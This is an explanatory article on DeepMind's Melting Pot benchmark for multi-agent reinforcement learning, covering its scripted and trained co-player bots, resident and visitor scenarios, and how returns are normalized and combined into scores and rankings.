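These are some of the bots in the 2022 release, with the response that earns a tested agent the most or that the designers recommend:

| Character | What it does | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (Prisoner's Dilemma) | collects mostly "cooperate" objects, whatever its partner does | defect |
| Unconditional defector (Prisoner's Dilemma) | collects mostly "defect" objects | defect against it, cooperate with others |
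| Grim reciprocator (Prisoner's Dilemma) | cooperates until partners have defected on it k times (k is 1, 2 or 3), then defects until the episode ends | cooperate |
| Noisy tit-for-tat (Prisoner's Dilemma) | answers defection with defection, and sometimes defects unprovoked | cooperate and forgive |
| Strong reciprocator, generous version (Coins) | after three mismatched coins within 150 steps, goes after its partner's coins for 75 steps, then takes any coin for 75 more | take only coins of one's own colour |
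| Turn-taker (Clean Up) | alternates between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | clean while it eats |
| Aggressor (Territory) | invades its neighbours and claims their walls | defend, or flee to free land |
| Do-nothing bot (Territory, Collaborative Cooking) | never acts | take the land it leaves, or cook without it |
| Rock, paper or scissors specialist | aims to gather several objects of its one kind before an encounter | watch it, then collect the counter |
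| Gullible bot (Running with Scissors) | watches what its opponent collects and tries to counter it | feint |

Several of these characters look the same at first. An unconditional cooperator and a grim reciprocator with k = 1 both cooperate until somebody defects. If a tested agent meets its partner 50 times in the prisoner's dilemma, and we ignore the starting objects that dilute each choice, cooperating throughout earns 3 × 50 = 150 with either partner. Defecting throughout earns 250 from the unconditional cooperator but only 5 + 49 = 54 from the grim reciprocator. The agent can learn which partner it has only by defecting, and a grim reciprocator will then stop cooperating. A single defection would safely gain 2 points against a bot with k = 2, but would lose at least 96 against a bot with k = 1. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that it is better to cooperate.

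An agent can also go wrong by assuming that every early defector will keep defecting. One bot starts out defecting, but if its partner punishes it by defecting back, it switches to tit-for-tat and becomes safe to cooperate with.

Even the do-nothing bots can test something, because the designers use them in pairs of scenarios. In one scenario on the Rooms map of Territory, eight tested agents share the world with one idle bot, and the land it leaves unclaimed could set off a fight among its neighbours. In the other, a single tested agent has eight idle neighbours and could take a very large share of the map. Agents that do well in the first scenario and badly in the second probably never detected that the bot was idle.

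### A partner with a skill that nobody could train

For Commons Harvest: Partnership, Leibo and colleagues had to work out how to test for an ability that no existing agent had. They knew from preliminary work that agents rarely learn to trust a partner with the second door, so they could not just train trustworthy bots.

The researchers knew that an agent alone in a room with one entrance learns to keep others out and then to harvest slowly. So they laid invisible tiles down the middle of the two-door room and penalised the bots for crossing them. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, which gave each of them an area much like a private room with one door. A tested agent paired with such a bot has a partner that guards one entrance and picks apples only on its own side.

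The solution is clever, but the bot's good behaviour has little to do with its partner. The line is not a real barrier, so a tested agent could cross it and strip the other half. Leibo and colleagues say that the bots do not understand trust in any general way.

### Where designed partners fall short

The bots can only be as varied as their designers' ideas, many of which are standard in game theory. The 2023 contest kept its final scenarios hidden, but Trivedi and colleagues deliberately matched them to the public scenarios and built the bots for both by the same process. Contestants could also read the code of the public bots, so the bots in the final test were new but of a fairly familiar type.

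Some bots also play their parts badly. The grim reciprocators of 2021 retaliated against everyone, not just the player who had defected, even though players in that game can be told apart by colour. One defection could spread until every bot was defecting. The crewmates in Hidden Agenda are "not particularly good at voting or detecting the impostor", so a tested impostor that wins against them has not necessarily deceived anyone.

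None of the bots learns during a test. Their memory lets them react to earlier events in the episode, but only in ways that training or a script has already fixed. The cooperators in Gift Refinements, for example, keep giving tokens to a player who never gives any back, which few people would do for long. A bot could also malfunction when it meets behaviour unlike anything in its training. Puppets are partly protected because the script will still count the cleaners correctly however strangely the cleaners move, but the network that carries out the script's commands may fail.

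Reinforcement learning finds the bots' detailed movements, but a person still decides on the character, writes the reward or script and judges the result. Random draws add some variety with little effort, but only to characters that somebody has already thought of. For example, a scenario can pick a new k for each grim reciprocator, or mix opponents that stick to rock with others that change to scissors after two encounters. Leibo and colleagues expected the bots to get better as learning algorithms did, with new agents joining the background populations over time. No new scenarios have been added since June 2024, so the suite has not benefited from later advances in this way.

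### How the bots compare with people

The bots also stand in for human strangers, yet Clean Up had been a popular model of human cooperation for years before anyone checked it against real people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested groups of five people in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. The groups kept the river clean when players could identify one another and track each other's contributions, but cooperation collapsed when players were anonymous.

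Ordinary self-interested agents do not learn to cooperate in this game. To reproduce the human pattern, the researchers added an internal reward for reputation. It mainly penalised an agent for having a worse cleaning record than its peers, and to a lesser degree for cleaning much more than they did. With it, the agents, like the people, cooperated when they were identifiable and failed to when they were anonymous. Both people and agents shared the work by taking turns, although the game allows other arrangements, such as dividing up the territory. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that only reputation could explain the results.

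On this evidence, the turn-takers in Clean Up are at least plausible as unfamiliar partners, but they make decisions differently from the people in the experiment. Melting Pot's turn-takers switch jobs on a timer, and its reciprocators count how many others are cleaning, regardless of who they are. The human groups needed to know who had done what. An agent could learn to handle every Clean Up bot in the suite without taking its own reputation into account, and then do poorly with people who keep track of it.

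## How tested agents and unfamiliar co-players are mixed

Designers must also decide how many bots will share the world with the tested agents, and this choice can reverse what a tested agent should do. In the eight-player Stag Hunt, a tested agent that joins seven hare-hunting bots should hunt hare too, for a sure 2 points, because hunting stag would earn it nothing. But if three such bots join five tested agents, four of the seven players that each tested agent might meet come from its own population. If those four hunt stag, the fifth should too. A joint stag hunt is worth 4 points, so it would earn an average of 4 × 4/7 ≈ 2.3 per encounter even with partners picked at random, and 4 if it could avoid the bots. (These figures ignore the objects that players start with.) Agapiou and colleagues include both scenarios in the 2022 suite.

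### The formal definition

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario by adding three things to a substrate M with N players:

- a vector c = (c₁, …, c_N) of ones and zeros, where cᵢ = 1 means that player i is focal and cᵢ = 0 that it is a bot;
- the focal population f, a probability distribution over the policies under test;
- the background population g, a probability distribution over the bots' policies.

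The tester draws a policy for each player i from

hᵢ(π) = f(π)^cᵢ · g(π)^(1 − cᵢ).

Anything to the power of 0 is 1, so this is a compact way to write "draw from f if the player is focal and from g if it is a bot". When four tested agents share Clean Up with three bots, c could be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The order matters in games where players start in different positions. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, for instance, two players begin inside the room with the apples. One scenario puts a tested agent and a bot there, and another puts two tested agents there.

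With the bots in place, the N-player game becomes a smaller game for the m focal players. The bots' choices become part of the environment's randomness, like the chance that an apple grows back. Suppose a tested agent in Coop Mining strikes gold, which gives two miners 8 points each if they mine it together, and a nearby bot joins in with probability 0.25. The strike then earns the agent 2 points on average, compared with 1 point for iron. Among bots that mine only iron, it would earn nothing. If the bots react to earlier events, the state of the smaller game must also include their memory.

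The result is the focal per-capita return, the average over the focal players alone:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ(π)],

where E is the average over the random draws of policies. The factor cᵢ removes the bots' own returns from the sum.

### Residents and visitors

In *resident mode*, the tested agents outnumber the bots. Leibo and colleagues use it mainly to see whether a population keeps cooperating when a few strangers join it. In one Clean Up scenario, three bots that never clean join four tested agents, so the four have to do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard before the bots eat all the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the three bots can eat them.

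A good score in resident mode can come mostly from how the tested agents treat one another. When a single bot joins seven of them in the prisoner's dilemma, six of the seven possible partners for each tested agent are familiar. In the resident scenarios of Commons Harvest: Partnership, both players who start in the room are tested agents. Agapiou and colleagues note that in one of these scenarios, cooperating with familiar partners is enough to do well.

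In *visitor mode*, bots outnumber focal players. It is often used to test whether a newcomer can observe local conventions and follow them without further training. In Bach or Stravinsky, a tested agent that prefers Bach visits seven bots that all choose Stravinsky. It gets a reward of 2 if it also chooses Stravinsky and nothing if it chooses Bach. In other scenarios the bots switch composer after every two encounters, so the visitor has to keep track of their current choice. The bots can also follow a bad convention. In Rationalizable Coordination, they may all collect a colour that gives 1 for a match although another gives 3, and the visitor still does best by collecting the same colour as the bots.

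Some visitor-mode scenarios involve no convention. In one Clean Up scenario, the tested group visits four bots that clean almost all the time and hardly eat, and the right response is to eat.

Many scenarios fit neither mode because they have equal numbers of tested agents and bots. Leibo and colleagues called these "half-and-half", while Agapiou and colleagues have no general name for them. About a third of the scenarios in the 2022 release pair one tested agent with one bot.

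### A visitor scenario in numbers

The berry-planting game Allelopathic Harvest shows what a visitor can lose by resisting a convention. It comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). In Melting Pot's version, sixteen players share 348 berry plants, which start evenly divided between red, green and blue. A player can replant an unripe berry in another colour, or eat a ripe one by walking over it. Each player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

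Berries ripen faster when more of the map has their colour. If b plants share a colour, each unripe berry of that colour ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ · b per step. With every berry unripe, the expected number that ripen in one step is therefore

5 × 10⁻⁶ × (b_red² + b_green² + b_blue²).

This comes to about 0.61 berries per step if all 348 plants are green, but about 0.20 if there are 116 plants of each colour. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but players with different tastes disagree about which. Planting itself also earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others.

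In the scenario, four tested agents that prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green. The table gives the total a tested agent would get over a 2,000-step episode if the map stayed in one state, players ate berries as soon as they ripened, and all sixteen players got equal shares of each colour.

| State of the map | Berries ripening per step | Berries per player | Points for a visitor that prefers red |
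|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 0.61 | 76 | 76 |
| Three quarters green, one quarter red | 0.38 | 47 | 52 |
| Even split of three colours | 0.20 | 25 | 34 |
| All red | 0.61 | 76 | 151 |

The visitors would score highest on an all-red map, but the twelve bots can replant faster than the visitors can. If the visitors keep a quarter of the plants red, they each score 52 points instead of 76, even though red berries are worth twice as much to them. The bots also score lower. Leibo and colleagues write of an earlier version of the scenario that visitors who persist with red can only make everyone worse off.

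That conclusion depends on how the players share the harvest. If the four visitors ate every red berry themselves and still got a full share of the green ones, they would score about 80 each, slightly more than on an all-green map. This is not very likely, because the visitors would have to keep the bots away from the red plants and stop them from replanting.

A visitor can do well even without planting green, by eating while the bots plant, so a high score does not show that it helped. The 2022 bots are also less persistent than assumed in the table, so the map may never turn completely green.

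A companion scenario puts four visitors that prefer red among bots that tend to plant red. Visitors that always plant red will score well there and worse among the bots that tend to plant green. Comparing the two scores helps distinguish agents that adapt to the local convention from agents whose preference happens to match it.

A visitor can see what others are planting because a player's avatar takes on the colour it last planted, though it may turn white when the player eats. Adjusting quickly is harder. In their original game with 24 players and five colours, Köster and colleagues found that agents can establish conventions and switch between them, even against their own preferences. But the agents' learning was habit-like, and such learners need repeated experience to change their behaviour. A visitor in Melting Pot gets no further training, so it must have already learned to look at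 what others are planting and adjust within the episode.

### What if everyone behaved like that?

The 2021 release also had a mode called *universalization*, with no bots. The tester draws one policy from the focal population and gives every player a copy of it. In self-play, by contrast, the players can be different members of the population.

Chicken illustrates the difference. In a large population with equal numbers of hawks and doves, a dove averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 per encounter and a hawk averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Under universalization, a dove meets only doves and gets 3, while a hawk meets only hawks and gets 0. The average across the two policies falls to 1.5, and the hawk's score of 0 shows that its policy depended on other players being different. In Clean Up, the same test identifies both free riders and players that clean so much that they hardly eat.

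In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained with OPRE, a learning method designed for games with several players, did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but scored poorly under universalization. Some of these agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

Version 2.0 appears to have dropped the universalization mode. Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor modes in their 2022 paper, and none of the scenarios they describe is a universalization test. The requirements on Google DeepMind's current project page also omit it. Neither source gives a reason, but one may be that the mode never tested how agents cope with strangers. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that researchers could easily build the test into training, and kept it because it helped to diagnose failures.

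### Why a fixed division of labour does badly

The tester draws each focal player's policy from f independently of the others. In both releases' experiments, f gives equal weight to every trained agent that can fill the slot. The same agent can fill several slots in one episode, but during training each agent controls at most one player.

Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up until two of them always clean and five always eat. Every training episode has exactly two cleaners, which is the most efficient number. Now the tester draws four agents to face the three free-riding bots. The chance that none of the four is a cleaner is (5/7)⁴ ≈ 0.26, and in those episodes the apples stop growing because nobody cleans. Another 42% of episodes have only one cleaner.

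Part of this loss comes from using only some of the trained agents. Even a tester who picked four of the seven agents without repeats would miss both cleaners one time in seven. Drawing each agent independently, which allows repeats, nearly doubles that risk.

A population in which every agent can clean, and does so when too few others are cleaning, works whichever of its agents are drawn. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed specialisation because they want generalists that divide the jobs among themselves during the episode. This makes sense for a fleet of self-driving cars, where nobody can control which cars meet at a junction. It makes less sense for a team that always works together, such as a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who don't need to be able to do each other's jobs.

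### Roles

The first release fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same kinds of observations and actions. In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues allowed some lasting differences between players by adding *roles*, which can change what a player sees and can do. In Daycare, the parent and the child see the same orchard differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, the role determines whether a player prefers red or green. By default, eight players prefer each color, whereas the 2021 reward rule gave everyone 2 points for red.

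The substrate is now the output of a *substrate factory* F rather than a single game. The factory takes a list of roles r = (r₁, r₂, …), one for each player, and returns a game for exactly those players. For example, some Fruit Market scenarios have eight apple farmers and eight banana farmers, while others have only twelve players in all. The focal population becomes f(π | r), a separate distribution of policies for each role r, and the tester samples a policy for each slot from the distribution for its role. A population can therefore specialise by role without penalty, but not within a role.

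A scenario now consists of the factory, a list of roles, the number of focal players and a background population. Only the factory is open to agents in training, so they have to be ready for different combinations. The Open map of Predator-Prey has several:

| Tested agents | Bots |
|---|---|
| ten prey | three predators |
| three predators | ten prey |
| one predator | two predators, ten prey |
| one prey | nine prey, three predators |

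The second row counts as visitor mode because the bots are in the majority, but the three tested predators are trying to eat the bots, not follow their conventions. In games with opposing roles, the mode indicates little more than which side has more players.

### What agents may do in training

Melting Pot compares training methods by testing the populations they produce. Leibo and colleagues use the term *multi-agent population learning algorithm*, or MAPLA, for any training process that produces a population of agents that can act at the same time, each with its own policy. Researchers train a separate population for each substrate because a policy for one may not fit the observations and actions of another.

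Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" in training, except using the test bots or test scenarios. Designers can give agents extra rewards during training, or let them see each other's observations and rewards. An agent that comes to rely on such information will do badly in the test, where it is missing. Designers can also build their own free riders and grudge-holders as practice partners. This is an obvious thing to try, because Leibo and colleagues expect a population to do well only if its training has covered behaviour similar to that of the bots.

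The test bots come with the software, so the rule against training on them depends largely on trust. The 2023 contest avoided this problem by keeping its final scenarios hidden. Information about the test can also leak in less obvious ways. Agapiou and colleagues did not use their populations' test scores to tune the learning methods. But they chose settings partly by how well each method performed as an exploiter, which is an agent trained directly on a test scenario, so their results are not completely independent of the test.

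*Molten Pot* (2026) openly departs from the rule. It is a benchmark for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings instead of playing. Its recordings, about a terabyte in total, come from 47 social scenarios on five Melting Pot substrates. In one setting, an agent learns from a single scenario with a fixed background population, and in another it learns from all the scenarios of a substrate together. These two settings measure how well an agent can learn about particular partners from data, so their scores are not comparable with Melting Pot's. Only a third setting separates training scenarios from test scenarios and so, like Melting Pot, tests how agents cope with strangers. The four learning methods tried on the benchmark had clear difficulty learning robust social behaviour from recordings alone.

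## How returns become scores

Every player ends a scenario with a return, counted in that game's points. Points from different games are not comparable. In the 2021 experiments, the highest return in one Clean Up scenario was 722.6, while the highest in one Running with Scissors scenario was 0.39. The designers therefore rescale returns before averaging them, but rescaling can give a poor result a good score.

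### Why only the tested agents count

The main raw measure is the focal per-capita return, R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ], which averages the expected returns of the m tested agents (cᵢ = 1) and leaves out the bots (cᵢ = 0). Testers estimate the expected returns by running many episodes. Trivedi and colleagues used 80 per scenario in the final round of the 2023 contest.

Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total return of all players, which might seem a more natural score for a suite about social behaviour, fails in zero-sum games because it is always zero. In one King of the Hill scenario from 2021, a team trained with V-MPO gained 627.8 points per agent against a team of bots, while a team acting at random lost 990.6 per agent. The bots' returns cancel these figures, so the total is 0 in both cases. The focal return differs between the two teams, but it does not measure what happens to the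 bots.

### The random agent and the exploiter

Leibo and colleagues rescale the returns in each scenario by *min-max normalization*:

score = (R̄ − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The lowest return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Two special agents roughly indicate where those ends should lie. The *random agent* ignores what it sees and picks every action with equal probability. The *exploiter* is exempt from the test's main rule and trains directly on the test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps, with its own return as its only reward. It shows roughly what a learner can achieve when the bots are familiar.

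However, R_low and R_high are the worst and best returns in the comparison, whichever agents earned them. The table shows how much this affects scores in two of the 2021 scenarios. A3C is an older standard learning algorithm. The last column shows what the scores would be if the random agent's return were always set to 0 and the exploiter's to 1.

| Scenario | Agent | Return | Score (worst to best agent) | Score (random to exploiter) |
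|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest: Closed, scenario 0 | V-MPO | 96.8 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| | A3C | 48.3 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| | Exploiter | 36.1 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| | Random | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Passable, scenario 0 | Exploiter | 268.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | A3C | 252.2 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| | Random | 247.8 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| | OPRE | 230.6 | 0.65 | −0.85 |
| | V-MPO | 161.5 | 0.00 | −4.27 |

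In Commons Harvest, A3C scores (48.3 − 0.2)/(96.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.50 if the top of the scale is the return of the best agent, V-MPO, but (48.3 − 0.2)/(36.1 − 0.2) ≈ 1.34 if it is the exploiter's return. The exploiter also learned with A3C, but it trained on the test itself and did worse than the A3C agent that trained in the ordinary way. The 0.50 depends on which agents are compared, because without V-MPO, A3C would have the highest return and score 1.00 for the same play.

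The cooking scenario has the opposite problem, because V-MPO did so badly that its return of 161.5 became the zero point of the scale. The random agent scores (247.8 − 161.5)/(268.0 − 161.5) ≈ 0.81, and OPRE scores 0.65 despite earning less than the random agent. All the agents earned 0.0 in self-play in this kitchen, so the bots must have done nearly all of the cooking.

Using the random agent's and the exploiter's returns as the fixed ends of the scale would not have worked in every scenario either. In another Commons Harvest: Closed scenario, both earned 0.0, so the formula would have divided by zero.

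### When the references fail

Leibo and colleagues give two main reasons why exploiters fall short. First, strong bots can be too hard for a beginner to learn against, whereas in self-play everyone starts out equally bad and the opposition improves gradually. Second, when several exploiters play Clean Up, each pursues its own return, so they run into the same social dilemma as any other selfish learners. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper reference.

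In the 2022 release, Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios where the original exploiter did no better than the random agent:

- five in the repeated version of Running with Scissors;
- four in Collaborative Cooking, one in each of four kitchens;
- three in King of the Hill;
- one each in Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Closed, Predator-Prey: Random Forest and Territory: Inside Out.

They fixed the five scenarios in Running with Scissors by training a new exploiter with OPRE, which did well. In the other eleven, they warn, the tested agents' scores look artificially high. The best of them can get a 1 however little it achieved. In one Clean Up scenario from 2021, for example, the exploiter and all three selfish algorithms earned 0.0, so prosocial V-MPO, which was trained on the group's average reward, scored a perfect 1 with a return of 28.4, compared with 188.6 in self-play.

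The random agent can also be an unreliable lower bound. In scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking in the 2022 release, it did better than every other agent. Agapiou and colleagues think this happened because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. An agent could therefore raise its score there by learning to do less.

In Coins, where players can make each other lose points, the random agent gets a large negative return, which sets the bottom of the scale far too low. Populations that defect usually earn around zero, and populations that cooperate would earn a lot. If, to use invented figures, the random agent averages −100, a defecting population −2 and the exploiter 10, the defectors score 98/110 ≈ 0.89. Even if a cooperative population earning 60 raised the top of the scale, the defectors would still score 98/160 ≈ 0.61. Agapiou and colleagues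 watched their agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite strong scores in all of its scenarios.

A normalized score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that an agent achieved 80% of what was possible. Anyone comparing algorithms on a particular game should look at the raw returns as well.

### Fixing the scale in advance

For the contest, Trivedi and colleagues took the reference values from the best and worst baseline results in the 2022 paper. So a new entry could no longer change the other entries' scores, and a score above 1 meant that an entry had beaten the best published baseline.

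But scores on a fixed scale have no upper or lower limit, so a single scenario can dominate an average. For example, if V-MPO's −4.27 in the cooking table were averaged with four perfect scores of 1, the result would still be below zero. The risk is greatest where the two reference values are close together, because small differences in return then become large differences in score.

Recent work on other multi-agent tasks also uses fixed scales, but with different reference returns. *SACHI* (2026) uses the lowest and highest average returns among the baseline methods. It excludes its own method, which can therefore score above 1. The scores still depend on which baselines the researchers chose to run. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) reports a random and an expert return for each task. For the task Spread, these are −79.14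 and −28.46, so a return of −40 becomes about 77 on a scale where random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. This scheme is easier to build on because later researchers can use the same two numbers.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners, sets a separate standard for each partner. Its measure, Best Response Proximity, compares an agent with an approximate best response to the same partner. This corrects for some partners being much easier to do well with than others. Melting Pot's exploiter has a similar purpose, and both standards are only as good as the training that produced them.

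### From many scores to one

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them, as both Leibo and colleagues and the contest organisers did. A plain average over scenarios gives more weight to games with more scenarios. Of the contest's 22 public scenarios, nine were in Clean Up, six in the prisoner's dilemma, four in Territory and three in Allelopathic Harvest, so Clean Up would make up 41% of a plain average and Allelopathic Harvest 14%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, deals with this by averaging the versions of each game before combining the games.

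Even with equal weights, one game can determine a ranking. The table gives invented scores for two populations on the contest's four substrates, on a scale where 1 is the best baseline's score.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Territory | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| **Mean** | **1.20** | **1.10** |
| **Interquartile mean** | **0.60** | **1.10** |
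| **Optimality gap** (lower is better) | **0.325** | **0** |

The specialist has the higher mean, although it loses on three of the four substrates and scores well below the best baseline on all three. Something similar happened in the contest, where the top two teams excelled on a few substrates and did very badly on others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked the entries on each substrate separately.

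The *interquartile mean* (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. As *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) writes it,

IQM(x) = (1/|I|) Σ_{i ∈ I} xᵢ, where I = {i : q₀.₂₅ ≤ xᵢ ≤ q₀.₇₅},

and q₀.₂₅ and q₀.₇₅ are the first and third quartiles. With four scores, this leaves the middle two. The IQM is popular in reinforcement learning because a few lucky runs can inflate an ordinary mean.

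The effect of the interquartile mean (IQM) depends on which scores are trimmed. Trivedi and colleagues applied it to episodes and found that the contest ranking held, although the teams were much closer together. If scores are trimmed within each scenario, the IQM removes lucky and unlucky episodes but doesn't correct for a team that owes its rank to one substrate.

Trimming whole scenarios can also discard the failures that a test like Melting Pot is designed to find. Suppose one population scores 0.8 on all eight scenarios, while another scores 0.8 on six and 0 on the two where it meets defectors. Both have an IQM of 0.8, because the two zeros are trimmed.

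The *optimality gap* keeps them. *SACHI* defines it as the average of max(0, 1 − x), which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. In the eight-scenario example, it is 0.2 for the first population and 0.4 for the second. Scores above 1 get no extra credit, so the specialist's 3.1 can't make up for its other results. But the measure relies heavily on 1 being a sensible target, which it may not be in the scenarios with failed exploiters.

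*JumpStart* found that the apparent best algorithm depended materially on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. Papers therefore increasingly report several aggregates with confidence intervals. *SACHI*, for example, gives the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap. For Melting Pot, it also matters whether the intervals cover variation between training runs or only between episodes. Playing 80 episodes reduces the effect of luck in play, but a population trained a second time might behave quite differently. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once per substrate, and Agapiou and colleagues three times, which leaves considerable uncertainty about the algorithms.

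### Elo and the problem of near-copies

Leibo and colleagues also report *Elo* ratings, a system from chess. Each player i has a rating θᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)).

A 200-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. Leibo and colleagues calculated one set of ratings for the competitive substrates and another for the rest, then rescaled each set so that the best algorithm got 1 and the worst 0.

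Chess players play each other, whereas two tested populations usually face the same bots separately. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) counts whichever agent scores higher on a task as the winner. By this rule, the generalist in the table beats the specialist three times out of four, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points. Min-max normalization doesn't affect this result because it preserves the order of agents within each scenario. However, the rule ignores the size of a win, so winning by 0.01 counts as much as winning by 2.

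A single rating also cannot represent a cycle. Suppose three populations finish in the order A, B, C in one scenario, B, C, A in a second and C, A, B in a third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two scenarios out of three. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds for every pair. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced a multidimensional version of Elo that can represent such cycles. Leibo and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that ranking agents by skill is complicated.

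Elo and the plain average also shift when somebody adds more tests of the same kind. Melting Pot has many closely related scenarios. In the 2021 version of Pure Coordination, for instance, three scenarios differ only in which colour the bots collect. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes *Nash averaging* as a remedy. In this method, one imaginary player chooses an agent to get a high score, while an opponent chooses a task to keep that score low. An agent's rating is its expected score against the opponent's equilibrium mix of tasks. Adding an exact copy of a task gives the opponent no new option, so the ratings stay the same.

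This remedy has its own drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, however many are available, and that evaluators can no longer give important tasks more weight. Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, removed that last restriction with the first rating that ignores copies in games with any number of players and any mix of interests. Let G_p(a) be player p's payoff when the players' joint choice is a, and let σ* be an equilibrium distribution over joint choices. The rating of a strategy a′ is

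r_p(a′) = Σ_a σ*(a) [G_p(a′, a₋ₚ) − G_p(a)],

where a₋ₚ stands for the other players' choices. This is the average amount player p would gain by always using a′ while the others carried on as before. In equilibrium nobody can gain by such a switch, so ratings are at most 0, and the strategies closest to 0 are the best. To choose among the many possible equilibria, the method makes the largest of these gains as small as it can, fixes the strategies that attain it, and repeats the process for the rest. The guarantee covers exact copies, so the three colour scenarios, which agents may not handle equally well, would still have some influence.

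Lanctot and colleagues compared several of these methods. Plain averaging was among the best on artificial data with 8 agents and 50 tasks, all scored on a common scale, but it was the worst on the results of 8 agents in 57 Atari games, rescaled with Melting Pot's min-max formula. In the Atari data, it put 26% of agent pairs in the wrong order on average over 10,000 rounds of sampling, compared with about 1% for a batch version of Elo and slightly less for a voting-based method. Nash averaging did badly on both kinds of data.

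This is a serious warning about Melting Pot's headline averages, though the Atari comparison was not quite neutral. Nobody knows the true ranking of those agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used as their standard the ranking that disagreed least with the agents' rankings in the individual games. That standard tends to favour methods that use only rankings.

### Profiles instead of a single number

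Any single number hides why a population did well. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest results to estimate a profile of abilities for each entry. They started from tags that mark what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Their model of the expected score in scenario i is

Λᵢ = Πⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ) ρ + δᵢⱼ θⱼ],

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise, θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is its base level when the demand is absent. With seven demands and ρ = 0.95, a scenario that makes none of them has an expected score of 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. If it demands reciprocity and the entry's ability there is 0.5, the expected score drops to 0.5 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.37. Because the abilities multiply, strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

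Some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some high-scoring ones. But the profiles depend on the tags, which people assigned by judgement. Tešić and colleagues dropped nine of the original sixteen tags because they duplicated others or were not associated with lower scores. For several entries, the tags predicted the scores poorly.

### Measuring what happens to the bots

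Two secondary measures cover the players that the main score leaves out. If a scenario has n bots, the *background per-capita return* is their mean return:

B̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − cᵢ) E[Rᵢ].

Leibo and colleagues rescale the bots' return the same way as the focal return. If a focal population scores well while the bots' return drops, it may be gaining at the bots' expense. In zero-sum games, the bots' return gives no information beyond the focal return.

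The other measure shows how evenly the bots' returns are spread. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ⁺), with rᵢ⁺ = max(0, rᵢ),

where both sums run over the bots. Suppose four bots earn 10, 10, 10 and 50. Three pairs differ by 40, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 80 = 640, so Q = 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If all four earned the same positive amount, Q would be 1.

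Leibo and colleagues write that Q is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/n, which is 0.25 with four bots and 0.08 with twelve. Q values are therefore not strictly comparable between scenarios with different numbers of bots. The index also treats a bot that lost 50 points like one that earned nothing, and it gives a perfect 1 if the tested agents leave every bot with the same tiny return, so it makes sense only alongside the background return.

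Chicken shows why both measures are useful. When Leibo and colleagues put prosocial agents among the bots, the bots' average return rose enormously, but equality fell slightly. They suggest that these agents probably gave way so often that bots could profit from them, but that not every bot found one.

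## How reinforcement learning agents perform

DeepMind tried three learning algorithms on both releases of Melting Pot, and none came close to mastering it. Other researchers have since proposed methods for training agents to cope with unfamiliar partners. Several report large gains, but they have changed the test so much that it is hard to tell which method is best, or even whether the newer methods beat the older ones.

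### The baseline algorithms

All three algorithms are *actor-critic* methods. The agent's network produces a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely.

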